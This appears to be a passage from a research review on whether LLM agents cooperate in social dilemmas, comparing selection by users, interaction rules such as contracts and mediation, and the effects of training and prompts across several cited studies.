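Without selection, Collective prompts would have kept half of the users on average. In groups of 64, they lost most of those users in all three games. In the public goods game, welfare, which is what the groups earned on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best, was little above the minimum. The selection view predicts this outcome, which did not require any agent in the simulation to be corrupted or discouraged.

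The combination of model and prompt that gained the most users depended on the game. GPT-5.4 Mini with a Selfish prompt ended with 65% of users in the public goods game with groups of 64, and with 80% in the collective risk dilemma. In the common pool game with groups of 64, Claude with a Selfish prompt led with 38%.

Willis and colleagues then changed the strength of selection and the number of games per generation. Each cell shows the percentages of users with Collective prompts in the public goods, collective risk and common pool games, in that order.

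| Setting | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker selection, β = 0.25 | 53, 26, 61 | 23, 24, 36 |
| Main runs, β = 1 | 40, 18, 56 | 11, 9, 19 |
| Stronger selection, β = 4 | 18, 24, 12 | 4, 3, 6 |
| 16 games per generation, β = 1 | 40, 19, 54 | 10, 9, 20 |

In every setting, welfare was at most 26% in groups of 64 and at least 49% in groups of 4. So the effect of group size is solid within this model of how users choose. The model assumes that users can see what others' agents earn. As the researchers acknowledge, it also leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and anything else a user might want besides payoff. All of these would slow the spread of selfish strategies, though none would obviously reverse it.

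### Was it group selection?

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection explains why groups of 4 did so much better. A small group is more likely to have only Collective prompts. If such groups earn far more than others, the Collective prompt can gain users even though it loses to the Selfish prompt in most mixed groups.

Chance alone can't produce this effect. Suppose half of all agents always give, and groups of 4 form at random. A giver and a free-rider each have a one-in-eight chance of being grouped with three other agents who all give, but the giver then earns 2 per round and the free-rider earns 2.5.

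The explanation becomes possible once strategies are conditional, because a free-rider that lands among three conditional cooperators soon has no one left to exploit. Suppose that one type of agent gives in the first round and afterwards gives only if everybody else gave in the round before. The other type never gives. In the public goods game with T rounds, the first type loses 1 − k/n by giving in the first round. If all its partners are of its own type, it then earns k instead of 1 in each remaining round. With a share x of the population playing this way, it does better on average than the free-riders if

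(k − 1)(T − 1) · x^(n−1) > 1 − k/n

In a game of 20 rounds with k = 2, conditional cooperators need to make up about 30% of the population to spread in groups of 4. In groups of 64 they need about 95%, because a single free-rider among 63 partners is enough to end cooperation. If they started with half of the population, they would therefore take over in groups of 4 and die out in groups of 64, even though the groups form at random.

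The strategies in the study resemble this type to different degrees. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies were closest to one that gives only if all three partners gave in the last round. Claude's and GPT's were closer to one that gives if at least one partner did, which lets a free-rider benefit from the group for longer. Gemini's Collective strategies were also the most common of the three kinds in groups of 4, with 17% of users compared with 13% and 9% for the other two. This is consistent with the argument.

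Other results fit less well. Collective prompts ended at 40% in the public goods game with groups of 4, below the 50% they would have kept with no selection, so selection lowered their share there too, but by less. When Willis and colleagues raised β, which sets how strongly users react to payoffs, from 1 to 4, the Collective share fell from 40% to 18% in the public goods game and from 56% to 12% in the common pool game. It should have risen if the Collective prompt earned higher payoffs.

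Varying the number of games per generation is less informative. Agents that play 16 games instead of 4 are less likely to meet only Collective partners, yet the results barely changed, which rules out lucky runs of such partners as the explanation. But a conditional strategy's average payoff in random groups doesn't depend on the number of games, so this comparison can't show whether conditional cooperation was advantageous.

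The common pool game suggests that the better outcomes at n = 4 came more from Selfish prompts producing fairly cooperative code than from groups of Collective agents outcompeting the rest. With β at 4 and groups of 4, 87% of users had Gemini with a Selfish prompt, yet welfare was 94%, slightly higher than in the main runs. Gemini's strategies for this game did well in small groups whatever the mix of prompts. Its Selfish strategies in the public goods game also gave more readily than those of the other models. They typically gave with a probability equal to the share of players who gave in the last round, as long as that share was at least a half.

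A user who asks for a selfish agent therefore does not necessarily get one that plays a self-interested strategy. In small groups, where others can see and respond to what one agent does, a model told to be selfish may benefit from restraint. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies for the common pool failed even when every prompt was Collective, reaching only half of the possible welfare.

### Selfish instructions and stronger reasoning

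The study varied a word in the prompt and the model used. It did not vary reasoning ability on its own, because the three models differ in many other respects too. Each model wrote its code in advance, so no agent reasoned during play. The results show that selfish instructions can gain users in large groups, but not that stronger reasoners gain users or that they would be the selfish ones.

An earlier version of the paper came a little closer. It tested six models and used "exploitative" prompts instead of selfish ones. In the common pool game, groups using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini earned close to the minimum unless most of their prompts were Collective. Two older models without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, did better without a Collective majority. Willis and colleagues noted that this was consistent with reasoning impairing cooperation. However,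 Mistral wrote nearly the same strategies whichever prompt it received, so its groups may have done better because it failed to follow the instruction to exploit. And DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was the most robust of the six in the public goods game, with good welfare even when every user asked for exploitation.

Connecting selection with reasoning requires another premise. For instance, better reasoners might write more profitable selfish strategies, or users might choose better reasoners for other reasons and get their selfishness as well. The second possibility has the same structure as the loss of accuracy in Pilgrim's market. Neither has been tested in a social dilemma where agents differ only in reasoning ability.

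### Selection in two-player games

The first experiments on selection among language models used two-player games, and their results were more favorable to cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and its partner receives double the amount. No two agents met twice, but donors saw how recipients had treated others, so an agent could gain from giving only through its reputation. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents replaced the rest and read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations and combined selection with copying, because the winners stayed in the population and newcomers could learn from their strategies.

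The outcome depended on the model. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate and earned the most. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and GPT-4o agents became less trusting over the generations. Letting agents pay to punish others raised Claude's earnings but did not help the other two models. Results varied between runs of the same model, and Vallinder and Hughes did not run a control without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that some of the change may have come from how each model rewrites the strategies it reads, regardless of which agents had earned the most.

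*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method of letting models write strategies as code. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes for a prisoner's dilemma of 1000 rounds. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Populations of twelve players then went through a Moran process. At each step, one player is chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and a clone of it replaces a player picked at random. This continues until only one attitude is left.

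If luck alone decided the outcome, each attitude would take over the population in one third of runs that began with equal numbers. Without noise, aggression took over in only 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and the style of prompt. GPT-4o's payoffs under the plainest prompt show why. An aggressive strategy beat a cooperative one by 2.09 to 1.55 per round, but two cooperative strategies earned 3.00 each when they met, while two aggressive ones earned only 1.81 each. In a population with four players of each attitude, a cooperative player would therefore average about 2.5 per round and an aggressive one about 2.1.

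This works only if a cooperative player has enough suitable partners. When eight of the twelve players are aggressive, the same payoffs give both attitudes 1.94 per round. Selection then favors neither attitude, and aggression took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its initial share of the players. With an even larger aggressive majority, aggression should have the advantage.

Errors also help aggression spread. When Willis and colleagues gave every action a 10% chance of flipping, aggression took over in 15% to 37% of runs from an equal start. They suggest that partners hesitate to retaliate because they can no longer be sure a defection was intentional, and that this lets a restrained exploiter get away with more.

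*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. From an equal start without noise, aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs, and cooperation was the most frequent outcome for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. When eight of the twelve players started as aggressive, aggression still fell short of its initial share in all twelve combinations without noise. With noise, it exceeded that share in three combinations, reaching 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with one of the prompts.

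GPT-5.4 Mini appears both in this study and in the one with 512 users. In the two-player game, its aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs when the prompt was plainest and the strategies started in equal numbers. In the public goods game with groups of 64, 65% of users ended up with its Selfish strategies. The prompts, payoffs and selection rules also differ, so group size may not explain the whole difference. Still, larger groups make it harder to punish a free-rider by no longer giving. In a group of 64, a member who stops giving one unit reduces the free-rider's payoff by only 2/64 of a unit, and reduces the payoff of each of the 62 other members by the same amount. Cooperators in large groups would need some other way to single out free-riders or commit them to cooperate in advance. When Tewolde and colleagues built such rules into their games, selection raised cooperation.

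## The view that the rules of interaction decide

On this view, a strong reasoner endangers its group only where the rules reward taking from others. Where repeated interactions or binding agreements reward cooperation, it should cooperate more reliably than a weak reasoner, because it can work out that cooperation is in its interest and carry out its plan without mistakes. Selection would also favor cooperation, since cooperative agents would score higher.

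### How likely another round has to be

Repetition is the simplest such rule. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 3, 1 and 0, agents that cooperate until one of them defects, and then defect for good, need a chance δ of another round of at least one half. The condition for other payoffs follows in the same way. Let R be what each earns in a round of mutual cooperation, T what a lone defector earns, and P what each earns when both defect. Defecting gains an agent T − R once and costs it R − P in each of the δ/(1 − δ) later rounds it can expect, so cooperation pays if

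T − R ≤ (R − P) · δ/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With R at 2, T at 3 and P at 1, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. *CoopEval* uses a continuation probability of 0.8, so an agent can expect four more rounds. If it defected, it would gain one point now and expect to lose four over those rounds.

The fourth payoff, the 0 for a lone cooperator, doesn't appear in the condition because the partner is assumed to cooperate. It matters when an agent is unsure what kind of partner it has. Suppose that a share x of the population uses the strategy just described and everybody else always defects. With δ at 0.8, a match lasts five rounds on average. Two conditional cooperators then earn 10 each and two defectors earn 5 each. When the types meet, the defector earns 3 + 4 = 7 and the cooperator 0 + 4 = 4. The cooperative strategy earns more on average if

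10x + 4(1 − x) > 7x + 5(1 − x), which gives x > 1/4

So even when δ is well above the threshold, selection favors cooperation only if at least a quarter of the population already cooperates conditionally. Below that share, the same rule leads to universal defection. The rules determine which outcomes are stable, but which of them comes about also depends on the starting population.

### Four kinds of rule

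*CoopEval*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the main evidence for this view. Tewolde and colleagues compared four kinds of rule, which they call mechanisms, across the same games and models. None of the mechanisms prevents an agent from defecting or adds points to the game.

Under repetition, the same players meet round after round and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.

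Under the reputation mechanism, players change partners at random every round, so an agent cannot repay a partner directly. Instead, it sees the new partner's record and can treat that partner as the partner has treated others. One version shows only the partner's own recent rounds, while another also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done before they met, and so on further back.

Under mediation, a player can delegate its decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2, while acting alone earns at most 1. If the partner acts alone, the mediator defects, which is also the best the player could do alone. Delegating therefore never earns less than acting alone. This would not hold if the mediator cooperated even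 for a lone delegator, because a defector could exploit it.

A contract sets payments between players based on their actions, and it takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose that a defector must pay its partner 2 points. Whether its partner cooperates or defects, a player now earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation becomes the dominant action.

The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. The agents then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract. This makes the test harder than one with a ready-made contract, and more relevant to agents that have to negotiate their own terms.

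Tewolde and colleagues point out that if players can only exchange promises or hear recommendations, defection remains the dominant strategy, because breaking a promise has no consequences.

### Six models in four games

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the trust game, an investor who has already placed 1 dollar with a partner decides whether to add 4 more. The partner's business quadruples the money, and the partner either splits it evenly or keeps it all. If the investor adds the 4 dollars, an even split gives each player 10 dollars, while keeping everything gives the partner 20.

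A δ of 0.8 is also high enough to make cooperation stable in these games. The formula gives a threshold of 0.5 for the public goods game and 0.25 for the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, only the partner can gain by defecting, and its threshold is (20 − 10)/(20 − 4), or 0.625.

Every model played with every combination of the others. The table shows average earnings on a scale where 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column shows the average after selection, in which users move to higher-earning models over 1000 steps of the replicator equation.

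| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | All four games | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not measured |
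| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated much, in about half of its choices in the two-player games and a fifth in the public goods game. Cooperating left it at −0.13, below the level of universal defection, and selection eliminated it, so the selection view is right in that condition.

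Contracts did best on average, mostly because of the public goods game, where repetition recovered only a third of the possible gain. A contract penalizes only the free-rider, whereas an agent that punishes a free-rider by no longer contributing also hurts the third player. *CoopEval* has no group larger than three, so it is unclear whether its contracts would remain effective in the groups of 64 that Willis and colleagues simulated.

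Models that reasoned better generally cooperated better. With mediation, Claude and both versions of Gemini earned between 0.85 and 0.87, GPT-5.2 earned 0.76, Qwen 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have served them well. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that an action was dominant and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". These failures of competence also reduced what their partners earned.

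But Gemini did about equally well with and without reasoning. It earned 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without under repetition, 0.87 and 0.85 under mediation, and 1.06 and 1.14 under contracts. (Scores above 1 are possible because contracts move points between players.) This is the only comparison in the study that keeps the underlying model the same, and there is no sign in it that extra reasoning makes a model a better or worse partner. The differences between models probably reflect general ability and training more than the amount of reasoning before each move.

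Strong models also helped by writing good rules. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made full cooperation at least as profitable as any alternative, whatever the other players did. The trust game was harder, and Claude had a success rate of 83% while the other models ranged from 50% to 67%. Since only one proposal takes effect, a single capable agent can supply the terms for everyone. For most combinations of rule and game, at least one proposal won unanimous approval in 70% to 90% of cases.

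Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave in their written reasoning. Under every mechanism, the most common reasons for cooperating were maximising one's own points and playing an equilibrium strategy. The view predicts this, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, and some of the reasoning GPT-5.2 classified was its own.

### Selection with the rules in place

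The last column of the table contains the strongest evidence against the selection view. Selection lowered welfare from 0.07 to 0.02 without a mechanism, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, even though repetition involves no binding commitment. Models that cooperated with other cooperators gained users, while models that occasionally defected lost users as their victims and fellow defectors became rarer.

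In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen had the second-highest earnings when all six models were equally common. By the end it had the second-lowest, and selection had nearly eliminated it, GPT-4o and the reasoning version of Gemini. Claude had sometimes been too generous under contracts in the mixed population, but this mostly stopped mattering once the occasional defectors had dwindled.

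However, all the selection runs started with equal shares of the six models, and five of the six were willing to cooperate under most of the rules. The runs therefore don't show what happens when nearly everyone starts out defecting, and the calculation with x suggests that under repetition the result could then be the opposite. The runs also introduced no new strategies. They only moved users among the six models, and no developer built an agent to exploit the rules. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents trained to do so for future work.

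### Why reputation did poorly

In theory, reputation should have worked as well as the other mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium between selfish players under each mechanism, as long as those that rely on future rounds have enough of them. For reputation, the proof uses a strategy in which every player starts out labelled "good" and becomes "bad" by defecting against a good partner. Good players defect only to punish bad ones, and they stay "good" when they do.

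Agents need the longer chain of records to apply these labels. If an agent can see only that its partner defected last round, it can't tell whether the partner was exploiting someone or punishing a defector. Suppose every agent cautiously refuses to cooperate with anyone whose record contains a defection by either party. One defection then marks two records. In the next round, those two agents meet two new partners, who defect against them, and four records are marked. After another round it can be eight. One defection can end cooperation throughout the population this way. Defection spreads here purely by response, since no agent copies or prefers it.

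The longer records lowered average welfare from 0.32 to 0.23, when they should have raised it. This may be partly because the models handled long nested histories badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing two past rounds instead of three raised average earnings under the longer chain from 1.36 to 1.54 points, on a scale where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation. The models also ignored an incentive to protect their reputations, which is stronger for a selfish player when another round is more likely. When they saw only the partner's own record, their earnings fell from 1.54 points when the probability of another round (δ) was 0.7 to 1.32 when it was 0.9.

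The models defected against recent defectors 80% to 100% of the time, but they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. Because a good reputation brought no benefit, agents had little reason to build one. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all models except the Gemini versions defected at rates of 50% to 100%, so most players had a bad record from the start. In their written reasoning, the models cited uncertainty about the other players in 58% of cases and hardly ever mentioned reciprocity.

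People seem to manage this better. Tewolde and colleagues mention a human experiment in which participants gave more when help was passed on through third parties than when it was repaid directly. A visible track record is the most obvious safeguard for AI agents that keep meeting strangers, as in an open market, but it was the weakest of the four in these tests.

### What the rules depend on

Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models, game and rule three times. They don't claim that the results for single combinations are statistically reliable, and they draw their conclusions from averages over more than 50,000 decisions. The difference between no mechanism and contracts is far too large to be due to sampling error, but the finer rankings are less certain. For example, Claude's average in the public goods game with contracts was 0.85 points, with a stated margin of 0.62 either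 way.

Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. That strengthens the case for this view, because it shows that cooperation does not depend on generous agents. But it means that the near-total defection without a mechanism is not evidence of how the models behave naturally, and the results don't cover agents with other instructions.

Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. For example, an agent gains nothing by signing a contract that the others refuse. In the experiments, these models usually found the better equilibrium, which mathematics alone could not guarantee.

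Rules also depend on enforcement. In *CoopEval*, the software carries out contracts automatically and reports every action accurately, but real agents may be able to hide a defection. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested shared procedures against stronger models, mostly in tasks where agents had to pool information rather than in social dilemmas. In one task, sixteen clues were divided among several agents. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, working under rules that made sure all the clues reached the final decision, beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without such rules by 58 percentage points. But the rules lost their advantage when nobody could check the signals they relied on. A contract that charges free-riders has the same weakness, because someone must detect a violation before it can be penalized.

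Making agents cooperate with one another may not be good for anyone else. Sellers who agree on high prices, for example, have solved the traveler's dilemma, but their customers pay more. Tewolde and colleagues name collusion as a risk of their own methods.

### Scarcity and sophistication

The situation includes the amount of the resource as well as the rules for sharing it. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) argues that the ratio of a resource's capacity to the number of agents determines whether sophistication helps. His examples are electric cars that need charging stations and hospital devices that share a wireless channel.

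Johnson compared five populations of seven agents. In each of 500 rounds, every agent decided whether to try to use a resource with room for C of them, where C ranged from 1 to 6. In the simplest population, agents decided by independent coin flips. The other four added learning, a mix of different language models, both, or both plus a procedure that sorted similar agents into groups, which he calls tribes. The main outcome was overload, which occurred when more than C agents tried to use the resource.

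When there was room for fewer than half of the agents, the coin-flippers caused the least overload. When there was room for more than about 60%, the two most sophisticated populations brought overload close to zero. The curves crossed at a capacity-to-agent ratio near 0.5, and Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents. With 15 agents, grouping reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 but increased it by 8.9 points at 0.67. According to Johnson, tribes of about three agents each limit how many act in unison, which helps when places are few, but they also keep the agents from filling a large capacity.

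The title promises more than this design can support. The language models had between 124 and 410 million parameters, which makes them tiny by current standards, and they did no reasoning. Each model received a string of digits showing how many agents had tried in recent rounds, and assigned probabilities to the next digit. Outside code turned these into a probability q that there would be room. It then calculated the agent's chance of trying as

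p · q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

where p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 acts on the forecast, and an agent with p = 0 acts against it. "Learning" meant adjusting p, and the code, not the models, formed the tribes. So intelligence increased only in the sense that Johnson added parts to the system.

The coin-flippers also had an advantage. Johnson set their probability of trying at C/N, the ratio of capacity to population, whereas the other agents had neither number and had to find the right rate themselves. The two kinds of agent therefore differed in more than intelligence. With two places for seven agents, each coin-flipper tries with probability 2/7, and overload occurs in about 32% of rounds.

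The game is not a social dilemma, because no action is best regardless of what others do. If demand stays within capacity, the agents that tried score +1 and the others −1. If demand exceeds capacity, the scores are reversed. When places are few, overload can therefore produce a higher total score than a full but working system. With two places, the seven agents score −3 in total if exactly two try, but +1 if three try. With five places, they score +3 if exactly five try and −5 if six do. For N agents and C places, the switch comes at C = (N − 1)/2, where the ratio of places to agents is just under one half. That is close to the crossover in the results, so the scoring may account for part of what Johnson attributes to tribes. Agents that learn from these scores have little reason to avoid overload when the resource is scarce.

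Johnson reports that some individuals profited while the system failed. When the resource had a single place, agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds in the population with tribes, although the system was overloaded 92% of the time. During an overload, the agents that hold back win. Since at most about 8% of rounds were free of overload, the agents that followed their forecasts must have won at least 75% of all rounds by staying away from the resource rather than by free-riding.

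Johnson cites a further experiment he ran with Mori, in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same kind of game and the more capable models did worse. That result bears more directly on the title. The main study supports the narrower point that the same design can help or harm depending on how much there is to share. It doesn't show a self-interested strategy spreading in any of the three ways, because programmed sorting produced the tribes.

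### Intelligent people in repeated games

The view's best evidence that ability itself can promote cooperation comes from experiments with people. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) grouped participants by intelligence test score and had them play repeated games within those groups. Intelligence had a large and lasting positive effect on cooperation, while the personality traits of conscientiousness and agreeableness had only temporary effects.

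Intelligence had a strong effect in games where a player who stopped cooperating would gain immediately but lose later. In the working-paper version, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) suggested that this was because people with lower test scores more often fail to apply a rule they know and can even state, as psychologists have found. A player who forgets the plan in this way takes the immediate gain, and the partner retaliates. If so, intelligence would help less by changing what people want than by helping them stick to a profitable strategy.

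The payoffs made cooperation unusually attractive. In the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 from mutual cooperation and 25 from mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 50 and a lone cooperator 12. The threshold for δ was (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08, far below the actual value of 0.75. A defector stood to gain 2 once and then lose 23 in each of an expected three later rounds. If some players always defect and the others cooperate until someone defects, cooperating is the better choice once about 16% of partners cooperate this way, compared with 25% in *CoopEval*. The experiment shows that intelligent people find cooperation when the payoffs strongly favor it, but it can't show what they would do when the advantage is small.

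### Mixing people of different ability

In mixed groups, the more able players may lead the others to cooperate or take advantage of them. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested this with 214 participants in Heidelberg. On the first day, participants took a test of 36 visual puzzles. On the second, they played up to 42 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the same payoffs as before, each with a new partner. About half played in sessions separated by test score, and the others played in mixed sessions. Nobody told them how the groups had been formed, and only one participant guessed.

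Over the first 20 games, players in the high-scoring sessions cooperated about 10% more than those in the mixed sessions and earned 2.5 points more on average, while players in the low-scoring sessions cooperated about 22% less and earned 5.6 points less. Mixing therefore helped the weaker players more than it hurt the stronger ones and raised average earnings by roughly 1.5 points. In the later games, the gap between the high-scoring and mixed sessions was no longer significant, but the low-scoring sessions still lagged.

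This is almost the reverse of what happened when Li and Shirado grouped GPT-4o with o1, where the stronger reasoner gave less and its partners then gave less too. In Heidelberg the more able players kept cooperation going, and the others learned to cooperate. An important difference in the rules is that the prisoner's dilemma has only two players, so a defector's partner can punish it without hurting anyone else.

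The learning happened during the session. Test scores did not predict whether a person cooperated in the first round, but people whose partners had opened with cooperation later became more likely to open with it themselves, even against someone new. This resembles copying. But the new partners came from the same session, so participants may instead have been responding to the cooperation they had come to expect from that pool of people. To distinguish copying from response, Proto and colleagues would have had to move participants into a different pool.

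In mixed sessions, the stronger players were also less likely to cooperate after a partner's one-sided defection than in sessions among themselves. Low-scoring players showed no such difference. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which every player sometimes slips when carrying out a strategy, and players with lower scores slip more often. If two players each plan to cooperate until someone defects, and each has a 5% chance of slipping in a round, they get through four rounds without a slip about 66% of the time. If each has a 20% chance, they do so only about 17% of the time. A player who always defects has no such plan to forget, so slips reduce the rewards of conditional cooperation and make harsher strategies relatively better. Estimates from the participants' choices fit this pattern, with harsher play where errors were more common.

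Weak AI agents may pose the same problem for strong ones. GPT-4o's random moves in *CoopEval* look like defections to its partners, and a partner that retaliates every time would end up defecting without becoming more selfish. The partner's response could also depend on how it interprets the error. In earlier experiments that Proto and colleagues discuss, people became more forgiving when they knew the experimenter had introduced the errors. They may have seen no point in punishing a partner for something it couldn't control.

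Participants in Heidelberg didn't know how able their partners were. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma falls when experimenters reveal this. The more intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew that the partners had lower scores. AI agents may often be able to tell which model they are dealing with, so a mixed group could lose some of the benefit of the mixed sessions, even under rules that reward cooperation.

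## The view that training and instructions matter more than reasoning

This view holds that models differ in how often they cooperate because of their developers' training, the instructions they receive and the wording of the game, and that reasoning ability is the wrong variable to study. The game's rules can't explain the differences, because one model almost always cooperates and another almost never does under the same rules.

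In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 490 prisoner's dilemmas written as realistic stories. In one, a defence minister decides whether to accept a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each model played both sides. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated on both sides in 98% of the stories, GPT-5.2 in 59%, DeepSeek V3.2 in 8% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters did so in 77%. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between capability and the welfare that models achieved.

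Models that reason also differ widely in how often they cooperate. Cobben and colleagues analysed written reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.2, whose rates of mutual cooperation in these stories were 98%, 75%, 13% and 8%. Across all the games in the benchmark, reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was 27 percentage points more common when the joint outcome for the two players was bad, and reasoning about total welfare was 21 points more common when the joint outcome was good. What a model reasons about may therefore matter more than whether it reasons, although the model might be justifying a choice it would have made anyway. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because these models differ in size and in many other ways, as did the model families in Li and Shirado's experiments.

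### Personas and starting norms

Instructions can override most of these differences. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), three agents played a ten-round public goods game in which each agent either contributed 10 units or kept them. The prompt gave agents a cooperative or a selfish personality. Selfish agents contributed about 2% of the time when they ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1% on Mistral Large and never on GPT-4o. They hardly ever contributed even in games with a multiplier of 2.9, where an agent that contributed 10 units lost only a third of a unit on balance.

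Cooperative agents contributed more, but their contribution rates depended on the language of the prompt. For one model, rates differed by up to 29 points between English and Vietnamese prompts, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both. English prompts led to more cooperation in the public goods game, but the study's appendix, which classifies strategies in a prisoner's dilemma, reports the most unconditional defection in English. These results therefore don't establish which language makes agents more cooperative.

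The prompt also told every agent to maximise its personal payoff. This reinforced the selfish personality and worked against the cooperative one, so the selfish agents' near-zero rates reflect both instructions. Huynh and colleagues interpret Claude's 2% as a prosocial tendency that resists selfish instructions, but a two-point difference is weak evidence for that with only six to ten runs per model.

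A starting norm that agents can revise has much less influence. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated villagers who fish from a shared lake and starve if they catch too little. Each agent began with a one-sentence personal strategy, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". It then chose how much effort to put into fishing and could punish others, before updating its strategy and voting on a village rule. The prompts didn't explain how effort turned into fish or how quickly the lake recovered.

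The lake held at most 300 fish and regrew by r · R · (1 − R/300), where R is the stock left after fishing and r is the growth rate. Growth peaks at a stock of 150, so the largest catch the lake could replace each round was 15 fish in the harsh environment (r = 0.2) and 45 in the rich one (r = 0.6). Gupta and colleagues ran seven models with all-altruistic, mixed and all-selfish starts, ten times each, and stopped after 50 rounds if the village was still intact. The table shows how much of the variation in survival time each factor accounted for.

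| Factor | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the villagers used | 6% | 28% |
| Share of altruistic starting norms | 2% | 2% |
| Particular combinations of model and norms | 11% | 4% |

The effect of the norms in the harsh lake could be chance, and so could the effect of the combinations in the rich lake. Most of the variation came from differences between runs of the same set-up. Still, in both lakes the choice of model mattered more than the starting norms.

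The results of these two experiments are compatible. In the public goods game, the personality stayed in the prompt for all ten rounds and agents could not change it. In the fishery, an agent that began with a selfish sentence could rewrite it after one bad season, and the village's vote gave it a second rule to follow. Instructions seem to control an agent's behavior while they remain in force, and the model's own tendencies seem to reappear when the agent can revise those instructions.

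### The same instruction with different results

The effect of an instruction also depended on the model. In the harsh lake, villages of larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) survived longer with altruistic norms, while villages of smaller models overfished and collapsed early whatever their norms. In the rich lake, smaller models often did better with selfish norms, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved.

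In the rich lake, villages run by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, survived significantly longer than those run by any other model. They often reached the 50-round limit, even when they started out selfish, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o levelled off at around 30 rounds. R1's villages settled on a moderate effort and later raised it cautiously, while GPT-4o's kept their targets low. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that reasoning makes models take too much.

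An instruction to cooperate can even make a group worse off. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) found this with agents that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Three agents gathered apples in Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of simulated worlds for testing groups of agents. Apples regrow only near other apples, so taking the last apple on a tree kills the tree. Agents can also zap one another, which removes the target from the game for five steps.

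Agents without a personality earned the most, selfish agents came next, and cooperative agents earned the least. The instruction to cooperate made agents less likely to zap others, although zapping was the only way to stop overharvesting or reduce competition at a tree. It did little to restrain their harvesting, since agents approached a tree's last apple about equally often under every instruction. They treated "cooperative" as meaning peaceful. Mosquera and colleagues used one combination of models and ran each condition ten times, so their experiment shows that such an instruction can backfire but not which models are prone to this.

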